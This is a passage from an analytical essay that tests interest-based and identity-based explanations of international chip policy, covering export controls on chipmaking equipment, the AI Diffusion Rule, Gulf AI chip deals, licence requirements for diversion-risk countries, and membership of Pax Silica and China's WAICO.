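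The interest model predicts that the more exposed a country was, the less readily it imposed controls. This holds when South Korea is compared with either of the other two countries, but not when Japan is compared with the Netherlands. Three of the six possible orderings of the countries would match the prediction in at least two of the three pairs, so the model had an even chance of matching this well by luck. Even a perfect match would have had a one in six chance of occurring by luck.

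The identity model is hard to test here because identity doesn't vary among the relevant countries. Every country outside China with leading chip-equipment makers is a democracy and an American ally or close partner. No autocracy has a company comparable to ASML, so nobody can tell whether the allies aligned with the United States because they were allies.

Japan's rules also cost its industry less than the length of the list suggests. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose above 40 per cent in the year after the rules took effect, because Chinese factories were buying machines for older kinds of chip, which the rules did not restrict. China's share of ASML's sales rose for the same reason.

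### Shared fear and American leverage

The identity model correctly predicts an important part of the response. The Netherlands and Japan both restricted profitable exports to a very large customer that had threatened to retaliate, and neither has reversed its controls. A forecaster who predicted policy from interests, but considered only sales, would have missed this.

One explanation is that the allies fear China too. The Dutch intelligence services had warned about Chinese espionage for years, and in February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had stolen technical data. The Dutch letter of March 2023 gave three aims that serve the Netherlands' own security and commercial interests: to keep Dutch technology out of weapons, to avoid long-term dependence on others and to preserve the country's technological lead.

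American leverage explains the timing better. The Dutch licensed the EUV sale in 2018 and changed course only after Washington objected, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan restricted immersion machines until the United States had acted. In a January 2025 interview, Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said both that the Netherlands and the United States "are aligned" on China and that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" (Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025).

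American leverage comes mainly from the foreign direct product rule, which can cover foreign goods with few or no American parts if American technology was used to make them. Nearly all advanced chipmaking depends on such technology at some stage. In December 2024 BIS applied the rule to more foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. It did not exempt South Korea. Governments could therefore avoid American controls on their exports by imposing their own first, and the Dutch rule of September 2024 had already had much the same effect.

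American leverage can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch gave way over EUV even though the 25 per cent rule did not cover the machine (although Washington was already considering a lower threshold). Fear of China and American pressure probably both mattered, but neither had weakened when the Dutch retreated from the servicing deal at the end of 2024. The change was Trump's election victory. An interest theorist would say that the Dutch saw no point in making concessions to one administration just before the next arrived with its own demands. A constructivist would say that they trusted the new administration less. The retreat is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show on its own which is right.

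### Pressure to match American rules in 2026

The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would replace the exemption with a 150-day deadline for allies. If they missed it, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to their chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a summary by FDD Action, which supports the bill. The bill's Senate sponsors complain that American restrictions on equipment are stronger than those of close allies (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). Their complaint is partly commercial, since ASML and Tokyo Electron can do work in China that Applied Materials cannot.

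The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, answered parliamentary questions about the bill in May. His answers, recorded in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), show that the cabinet shares its partners' security concerns about uncontrolled exports of chip technology but objects to the American bill's reach and method. The bill calls for officials to refuse applications for whole countries by default, while Dutch and EU rules are neutral between countries and require a separate judgement on each application. This is a legal difference between democracies that agree about the danger, and a forecaster who knew only that the Dutch were worried about China would not have expected it to matter.

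China has given the Dutch another reason to object. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the countries that made them, and that Beijing is preparing a list of organizations that help carry out such laws. ASML could therefore face Chinese penalties for obeying Washington. It might face less risk under a Dutch rule that names no country.

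ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. These governments were democratic allies of the United States and shared an enemy with it, but they put their gas supply first. ChinaTalk doubts that allies would resist as hard today, because European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their countries, whereas equipment sales matter to particular companies.

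Sjoerdsma took the Dutch objections to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and members of Congress in June, and was due back in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had by then called the bill too broad and said it might be left out of this year's defence bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner had also insisted that allies should agree on export restrictions by consultation. If Congress passes the bill in January with the deadline unchanged, the allies will have until June 2027 to decide.

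## Which third countries may buy American AI chips

Most governments have no chip company like ASML or Samsung to protect, so they encounter American chip policy as customers. A forecaster wants to know how easily Washington will let them buy. From late 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to several dozen countries besides China. BIS drew these countries from its existing lists for arms embargoes, missile technology and national security. The combined list in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) begins with Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Bahrain, and also includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Buyers in Poland, India or Brazil needed no licence.

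In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule sorted countries into three tiers. It left 18 allies unrestricted, capped exports to about 120 countries and barred sales to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

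A company based in one of these places could buy as many chips as it liked after signing a certificate once. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the buyer had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the list, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed.

A country in the middle tier could import about 790 million TPP in total up to the end of 2027, or roughly 50,000 H200 chips. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per customer, about 1,700 H200s, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Companies that passed a security review could get far more, and a government could raise its country's cap by giving Washington assurances. BIS had left space below its list of 18 countries for governments that did so, but none was listed as of February 2025.

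Poland, Israel, India and Switzerland were in the middle tier, under the same cap as Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The tier included 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, and the European Commission complained that the United States was treating parts of a single market differently.

To test the label "democracy", a forecaster could have used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores 167 countries from 0 to 10 and classes those above 6 as full or flawed democracies. The 2023 edition came out in February 2024, eleven months before the rule. Without the United States, it gives this result:

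| | Top tier | Lower tiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 18 | 55 | 73 |
| Other regimes | 0 | 93 | 93 |
| Total | 18 | 148 | 166 |

A forecast that every democracy and no other country would reach the top tier was right for 111 of 166 countries, or 67 per cent: the 18 democracies that reached it and the 93 other countries that didn't. A forecast that no country would reach it was right for 148, or 89 per cent, but is useless because it misses every country that got in. The percentage of correct answers therefore isn't a good guide when one outcome is rare.

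All 18 countries that BIS put in the top tier in January 2025 were democracies. If BIS had chosen them at random, about ten would have been non-democracies. Regime type also predicted the bottom tier, since nearly all the countries under an American arms embargo are authoritarian in the index. Democracy looked like a requirement for the top tier, but three-quarters of democracies were still left out.

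A stricter label predicts access much better. The index rated 24 countries as full democracies, and 16 of them were in the top tier. The other two countries in that tier, Belgium and Italy, were flawed democracies. Predicting top-tier access only for full democracies gives the right result for 156 countries, or 94 per cent. The misses include Switzerland, Austria, Greece and Iceland. But a forecaster would have had to choose the stricter cut-off before seeing the list. Full democracies are also mostly rich countries with capable customs services, and BIS may have cared more about that than about their elections.

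The label "ally" falls between the two versions of "democracy". In the table below, "US treaty allies" means the other 31 NATO members plus Australia, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand.

| | Top tier | Lower tiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty allies | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Other countries | 3 | 127 | 130 |
| Total | 18 | 148 | 166 |

This label was right for 142 countries, or 86 per cent. The three top-tier members without a treaty were Ireland, Taiwan and New Zealand. The United States suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand in 1986, and counting that country as an ally adds one correct answer. The label gets several more countries wrong if it includes the Rio Treaty, a 1947 defence pact that covers much of Latin America.

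Interests don't explain the list neatly either. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make things that Nvidia can't do without, so one would expect Washington to keep them content. But the list also included New Zealand, which has no such hold over the industry, and left out Israel, which has one of Nvidia's largest engineering centres. The interest-based prediction was that access would depend on money, energy and guarantees against diversion, yet the rule capped access for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had plenty of money and energy.

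In the preamble to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it aimed to ease exports to places that raised no national security or foreign policy concerns. An autocracy could pass that test in principle, but none did.

### How the rule ended

BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days to comply. United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how industry, allies and experts attacked the rule during that time, partly for its vague language. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it. BIS also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, in the same document as the remote-access control.

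The rule remained in the regulations for those 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts they had to follow. It had restated some older requirements, including one for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) stated in guidance that its promise not to enforce the rule had never covered chips for companies with headquarters in China. Quartz (2026) explained that the issue was whether Chinese AI developers had obtained advanced processors through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

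Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, Polish, Swiss and Indian buyers could again import chips without a licence. Gulf buyers still needed one.

### The Gulf agreements

BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule on the same day that Trump landed in Riyadh with a group of American executives, including Jensen Huang. The Gulf states had already been preparing for an agreement since at least 2023, and the first concession was a company's decision to stop dealing with China.

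G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms, including ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. By February 2024 G42 had sold its Chinese holdings. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments had helped negotiate.

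The UAE itself kept hedging. In January 2024, a few weeks after Xiao's interview, it joined BRICS, a group in which China is the largest economy. The choice Washington forced applied to just one company's computers, so a forecaster who had asked only whether the UAE would "side with" the United States would have had trouble scoring the answer.

The agreements of May 2025 were much bigger. Saudi Arabia's new state-owned AI company, Humain, arranged to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the first of several hundred thousand. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42 would build it, and American companies would run most of the computers. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to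 G42.

The licences came more slowly and allowed far less:

| Announced | Buyer | Quantity | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE, all buyers | Up to 500,000 chips a year | Preliminary plan |
| November 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Delivered under Biden-era licences |
| November 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Licensed in September |
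| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips | Approved, with security and reporting conditions |
| November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips | Approved, with the same conditions |

At about 36,000 TPP each, 35,000 Blackwell chips come to 1.26 billion TPP. That is about 60 per cent more than the Diffusion Rule's ordinary three-year cap for a whole country, but only about a third of what the preliminary plan would have given G42 in its first year. Approved chips must still be delivered, and they can't be used until a building has power and cooling for them. The Abu Dhabi campus was due to open its first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the planned total, in 2026.

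The Gulf states wanted to earn money from something other than oil, and becoming major suppliers of compute would help. In exchange, they offered capital, energy and land. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and in May Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion. The UAE's pledge is more than twice its annual economic output, so it can't be counted on. The UAE also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it hosts. American developers, short of electricity at home, got sites where the government could supply power quickly. The United States also kept Huawei out of a rich market.

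Trump's family may have gained as well. In May 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, arranged to pay for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a Trump family company. The White House denied any connection with the chip agreement. Moravcsik's domestic version of the interest model allows for leaders' private interests, but the payment alone doesn't show that Trump's private interest affected the agreement.

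Members of Congress from both parties objected to the agreements, fearing that the chips would end up in China or that Chinese companies would rent time on them. They pointed to G42's history. Others worried about placing so much compute in a monarchy that might one day use it against American wishes. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that the server racks weigh about two tons, so an inspector can visit the building and count them. This addresses smuggling well, but counting racks doesn't show who is using them remotely.

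The UAE scored 3 out of 10 in the 2023 Democracy Index and Saudi Arabia scored 2, so a forecaster relying on regime type would have had no reason to expect either agreement. Regime type also can't explain why access improved within months, since neither monarchy had changed. The investment pledges, which were public weeks or months beforehand, were a better indicator. But the Gulf states had been rich under Biden too. The biggest change was the new president, and with him how much the US government valued foreign investment.

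The identity model did better on procedure. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the older licence requirements for the groups of countries in which BIS had placed the Gulf states. Humain needs permission for every large order, while a Polish company doesn't. An identity-based forecast would have been right about who would need a licence but probably wrong about who would receive the most chips.

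### The five-country list

The November 2026 rule also added a licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason in its summary as a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a few pages later calls the same risk "unacceptable". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a worse status under American export rules.

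There was public evidence of diversion for the four Southeast Asian countries. Much of it consists of allegations that no court has tested:

- **Singapore:** In early 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over who would finally use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, the Singapore company under suspicion in the Nvidia scandal.
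- **Malaysia and Thailand:** In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China through the two countries. They said that 400 A100s had arrived and that agents had stopped later shipments of better chips.
- **Indonesia:** The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same month that a Shanghai company had gained the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. The arrangement appears to have been legal at the time.

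These cases differ greatly in size, and they include only smugglers who were caught. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to show which country was the main route. Trade figures can also mislead. Nvidia billed about 18 per cent of its sales to Singapore in its 2025 financial year but shipped less than 2 per cent there, because multinational customers use Singapore offices to handle their invoices.

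Singapore's government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their link with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The government is discussing the details with Washington.

Brazil is the exception, and BIS never explained why it was on the list, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026). The article identifies the most likely reason as a large data centre that TikTok has planned at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, already needed an American licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, but a Brazilian company could have bought them without one and rented them to TikTok. The remote-access control might not have stopped this, because it exempts the recommendation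 systems that social media companies run. If Pecém is the reason, BIS was trying to prevent something that had not yet happened.

### Exempt companies and listed allies

The licence requirement doesn't apply to chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. Exporters only have to file monthly reports on these sales (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

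The exemption can be defended on security grounds, since American courts can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage in one of the fastest-growing markets for data centres. A forecaster can't separate the two motives from the exemption alone, but can rule out the explanation that being from an allied democracy is enough, because a Japanese or British company building in Malaysia gets no exemption.

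Regime type would not have predicted the list. The 2023 Democracy Index rates all five countries as flawed democracies, so a forecaster who relied on it would have expected each of them to get easier access than the Gulf monarchies. (BIS already required licences for many of the autocracies that worried it, so it had fewer left to add.) Regime type fits the list better when measured by Freedom House, which rates countries as free, partly free or not free and counts only Brazil of the five as free. But many countries that are less free than Malaysia stayed off the list.

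Alliance status was little better as a predictor. Thailand has been an American treaty ally since 1954. Brazil is a party to the Rio Treaty, and in 2019 Trump named it a "major non-NATO ally", which makes it easier to buy arms. Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States, but American warships use its naval base and it has joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI and chip supply chains.

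The interest model also has a problem here, because Malaysia had tried to provide the guarantees that were supposed to secure access. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for trade in high-end American AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) credited Malaysian officials for this in a letter to Lutnick that October, but still called the country "a high-risk transshipment point". The UAE, which also had a doubtful record, received more chips. Unlike Malaysia, it could offer hundreds of billions of dollars in investment as well as guarantees. The Emirati guarantees may also have been stronger, since they covered a few large sites with American operators, while Malaysia has many data centres with many owners.

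A forecaster's best advance indicator was a leak, reported by Bloomberg in July 2025, that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to require licences for Malaysia and Thailand. The draft rule covered two of the five countries 16 months early. The cases in Singapore and Indonesia would have suggested two more, but almost no one would have expected Brazil.

Diversion alone doesn't explain which countries stayed off the list. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent had gained access to Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company with a data centre in Osaka. The case resembles the one in Jakarta, yet BIS listed Indonesia but not Japan. Japan has stricter export controls and no comparable record as a smuggling route, which may fully explain the difference. Washington may also give a close ally the benefit of the doubt, in which case the label of ally helped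 Japan in a way it didn't help Thailand.

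## Who joined Pax Silica and China's AI cooperation organisation

In March 2022 the Biden administration proposed the first American plan for a chip alliance, under which the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would coordinate their chip supply chains. Newspapers called the group "Chip 4". Officials held a preliminary meeting that September and a video conference the following February, but they never agreed on common rules. A forecaster working from identity would have expected a close alliance, because all four were democracies and the three in Asia relied on American military support.

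South Korea was the most reluctant. China and Hong Kong bought about 60 per cent of its chip exports, and its government insisted that Pax Silica was not meant to exclude China. The government was also wary of joining a formal body with Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. South Korea's Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC compete for the same customers, so they had little reason to share order data.

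### How Pax Silica grew

The State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. American officials call it a "coalition of capabilities", meaning that countries belong because of what they can contribute to the AI supply chain.

| Month | New signatories of the founding declaration | Total |
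|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| March to May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* gives the latest count, which is also 25 as of August. Other counts differ because some include the European Union, which signed in June, or the Netherlands, which takes part without having signed.

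### The three texts

The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to AI models. The signatories plan to cooperate on screening investments and enforcing their rules for protecting sensitive technology. They object to "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", which are standard American complaints about China, but the text doesn't name China. The declaration doesn't mention democracy, and it ends by basing the partnership on "trust, technological complementarity, shared interests", which is close to how an interest theorist would describe it. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding when announcing that Singapore had signed.

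At a second summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported. At least ten of the 35 countries had not signed the founding declaration, so a forecaster should treat the two lists separately.

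The San Francisco Declaration followed in November 2026 and concerns the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. It sets up five working groups to coordinate protection but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

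These are exactly the first ten countries to sign the founding declaration. Regime type would not have helped identify them. The 2023 Democracy Index classes 21 of the 25 members as democracies, and 8 of those 21 signed in San Francisco, as did 2 of the other 4. Two Gulf monarchies signed, but Germany, Sweden, Finland and Norway did not.

None of the three texts appears to require a government to change a law or give up a sale. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a country would do under pressure, much like a vote in the UN General Assembly. The lack of such requirements also helps explain how South Korea could join Pax Silica after avoiding close involvement in Chip 4, even though its exports to China still mattered.

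### What the early members supply

The table sets each early member's main contribution beside its class in the 2023 Democracy Index.

| Country | Signed | Main contribution | Regime type |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December | Chip design, AI models, chipmaking tools | Flawed democracy |
| Japan | December | Chipmaking tools and chemicals | Full democracy |
| South Korea | December | Memory chips | Full democracy |
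| United Kingdom | December | Processor designs, AI research | Full democracy |
| Australia | December | Lithium and rare earths | Full democracy |
| Israel | December | Chip designers, cybersecurity | Flawed democracy |
| Singapore | December | Chip factories, a major port | Flawed democracy |
| Qatar | January | Capital, gas, helium for chip factories | Authoritarian |
| UAE | January | Capital, energy, data-centre sites | Authoritarian |
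| India | February | Engineers, a large market | Flawed democracy |

Regime type predicts the order in which states joined better than one would expect of a "coalition of capabilities". The first seven signatories were all democracies, although Singapore only just qualified, with a score of 6.18. The Gulf monarchies joined next, but only a month later, and the UAE had already attended the first summit, according to MDDI (2026). Such a short delay is weak evidence that US officials objected to their form of government.

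Qatar's entry into Pax Silica would have surprised a forecaster who relied on Huntington's civilizations. Qatar joined a group that included Israel four months after Israeli aircraft had bombed Hamas leaders in Doha, its capital. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) presents the two countries' participation as something decades of diplomacy had failed to achieve. That seems to overstate the importance of a non-binding text, but both governments evidently thought access to American technology was worth being in the same group.

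Neither column explains why India joined late. India had the same pool of engineers and the same electoral system in December, when it was absent, as in February, when it signed, but its relations with Washington had changed. The United States had imposed tariffs of 50 per cent on many Indian goods in August 2025, and on 2 February 2026 Trump announced a trade deal that cut them. India signed the declaration 18 days later. Someone following the trade talks could have forecast the date fairly well.

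Across the whole membership, regime type helps predict who joined Pax Silica. Leaving out the United States, 20 of the 73 democracies in the index (27 per cent) had signed by August, compared with 4 of the 93 other regimes (4 per cent), which were Qatar, the UAE, Kazakhstan and El Salvador. A forecaster who knew only that a country was a democracy should have thought it about six times as likely to join, but should still have given it a low probability, because nearly three-quarters of democracies stayed out. Earlier American policy was not a reliable guide either. Only 9 of the 18 countries in the Diffusion Rule's top tier have signed, while India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf members came from its middle tier.

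The supply column is harder to test because almost any country has something to put in it. Greece has shipping, Chile has copper and lithium, and Panama has its canal. At the June summit Helberg announced "Pax Pass", which is supposed to speed the members' AI cargo through Panama. If a forecaster counts all of these as capabilities, the theory predicts that almost any country will join.

A stricter version, which looks only at countries with a large share of something scarce, gets several cases wrong. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, Malaysia packages and tests about 13 per cent of the world's chips, and Brazil has some of the largest rare-earth reserves. All three are democracies in the index, so both columns predict that they would be in Pax Silica, but none of them is, and all three joined China's organization.

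The Philippines, a much smaller nickel producer than Indonesia, joined in April 2026. It is an American treaty ally, but it also stood to gain from joining. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* reports that the State Department outlined plans the same day for a 16.2-square-kilometre industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila. But members' interests can also conflict. The head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site later said that Washington had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied asking for immunity.

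In Latin America, the ideology of the government in office predicted membership better than either column. All six signatories (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay) had right-wing governments when they joined. Brazil, Mexico and Colombia had left-wing governments and are not members. Ideology is a kind of identity, and it accounts for El Salvador, which is neither a democracy nor an important supplier. However, friendly governments also had an interest in keeping US favours. Argentina had received a $20 billion currency swap from the US Treasury in October 2025, when its peso was under pressure. The pattern was also found by looking at the list afterwards, so it needs testing on the next countries to join.

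Governments themselves use labels loosely. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) described the initiative as cooperation among "like-minded countries" in June, when its members already included Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan. A phrase that covers both Sweden and Qatar is little help in predicting who will join.

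### Taiwan and the other absentees

The Elcano Royal Institute lists Taiwan as a guest at the founding of Pax Silica, along with Canada, the EU and the OECD. On either theory, Taiwan should have been among the first to sign, because it is a full democracy and the home of TSMC. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts Taiwan and the EU as part of the grouping, alongside the 24 countries that were members in June. Other lists still call Taiwan an observer.

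Both models probably help explain why Taiwan is not among the signatories. None of the seven founding signatories formally recognizes Taiwan as a state, and signing an intergovernmental text alongside it would come close to doing so. Whether Taiwan counts as a state is a question of identity, but the harm members would risk by answering it depends on China's power to retaliate, which is a matter of interest. Members also lose very little by leaving Taiwan out, because TSMC sells to their companies anyway and Washington can make separate arrangements with Taipei. A forecaster could easily have foreseen the problem over recognition, since it had already made South Korea uneasy about Chip 4.

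Canada is absent even though it is a NATO ally with large mineral deposits, and recognition doesn't explain why. Bean notes that critics find the membership inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Trump had broken off trade talks with Canada in October 2025, less than two months before the first summit. As with India, relations with the White House seem to predict membership better than the country's politics or mineral deposits do.

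The Netherlands is also puzzling, though less so. Its government sends officials to the meetings and has ASML to contribute, but has not signed. It may be avoiding a text that mentions enforcing technology controls while Washington is pressing it for more controls. If so, the Dutch think Washington could later use even a non-binding promise in bargaining.

### Singapore's two announcements

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, at about the same time that BIS put it on the new licence list for AI chips. BIS was treating Singapore as a route for technology leaks while another part of the US government was welcoming it as a partner in protecting technology.

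Both decisions aim to stop chips from reaching China, so they conflict less than they seem to. Washington had more reason to want Singapore's help if it thought Singapore was part of the problem. The episode does rule out a forecast that membership brings easier access to chips. Qatar, Singapore and the UAE were among the nine foreign signatories in San Francisco, and all three are subject to the chip licence rules.

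Singapore's response was restrained. Besides defending its reputation as a business hub, the government said it was working with affected companies to understand what the rule would mean for them, as Ang reported. Thailand, which is on the same list but outside Pax Silica, reacted similarly. Its vice-minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to become a transshipment hub. Both governments depend on American chips and have little to gain from a public quarrel, so an interest-based forecaster would expect them to react alike.

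Singapore was also considering an invitation from China to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 9 September its digital minister told parliament that joining any initiative depended on the initiative's objectives, the areas of common interest, how it fitted existing ties and "Singapore's overall interests" (MDDI, 2026). She mentioned neither democracy nor alliances. Because she gave these reasons before any decision, a forecaster could use them, though cautiously.

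*新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, quotes analysts who describe the choice similarly. Joining could give Singapore more influence over AI standards, if the organization turns out to be independent, and would reduce its reliance on the United States, but it could also bring American technology sanctions. The November licence requirement complicates the decision because it showed Singapore that staying out of WAICO does not guarantee easy access to chips, and that Washington can restrict them quickly.

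### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). The plan was not formally approved that year. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent, Shanghai-based intergovernmental organization that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. Before the signing, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented WAICO as an answer to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide.

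The 29 founders of China's AI cooperation organisation include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to 37.

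WAICO has a more formal basis than Pax Silica because an agreement between governments establishes it as an organization with a headquarters. But many states must ratify such an agreement before it binds them, and the list of signatures doesn't show how many have done so. It is also too early to tell whether members will get useful models, training or computing power from WAICO, or mainly conferences.

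Many of the members are authoritarian, but the index classes Brazil, Serbia, Indonesia and Malaysia as flawed democracies, so "autocracies' club" would be a poor description. Most of the members are developing countries that could use cheap AI and have no leading AI companies of their own to protect. That fits the interest model, although many countries that have not joined are in the same position.

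Brazil's membership of WAICO may be another reason, besides TikTok's planned data centre, that it is on the American licence list. Indonesia and Malaysia, also founding members, are on the list too. But membership was at most one consideration, because BIS did not add Serbia, another founder, and added Singapore and Thailand, which were not founders.

### One country in both groups

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration on 26 June and the WAICO agreement on 16 July. In September, 商傳媒 described it as the only country in both. It has obvious reasons to hedge, since it borders China and Russia, produces around 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium, and has other minerals that the United States would like to buy from a supplier other than China.

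American officials did not want countries to belong to both groups. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that Washington planned to tell its partners to choose a side. The State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that countries in China's framework could not also belong to Pax Silica. China Money Network's *United States Urges Countries to Choose Sides in Global AI Race* (2026) paraphrased part of the draft as saying that being part of everything amounts to being part of nothing. Kazakhstan was still in both groups a month later.

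The forecast of two closed blocs can be checked with some arithmetic. Leaving out the United States and China, 24 countries had joined Pax Silica and about 36 had joined WAICO by August, out of 191 other members of the United Nations. If countries had joined each group independently of the other, the expected number in both would be:

24 × 36 ÷ 191 ≈ 4.5

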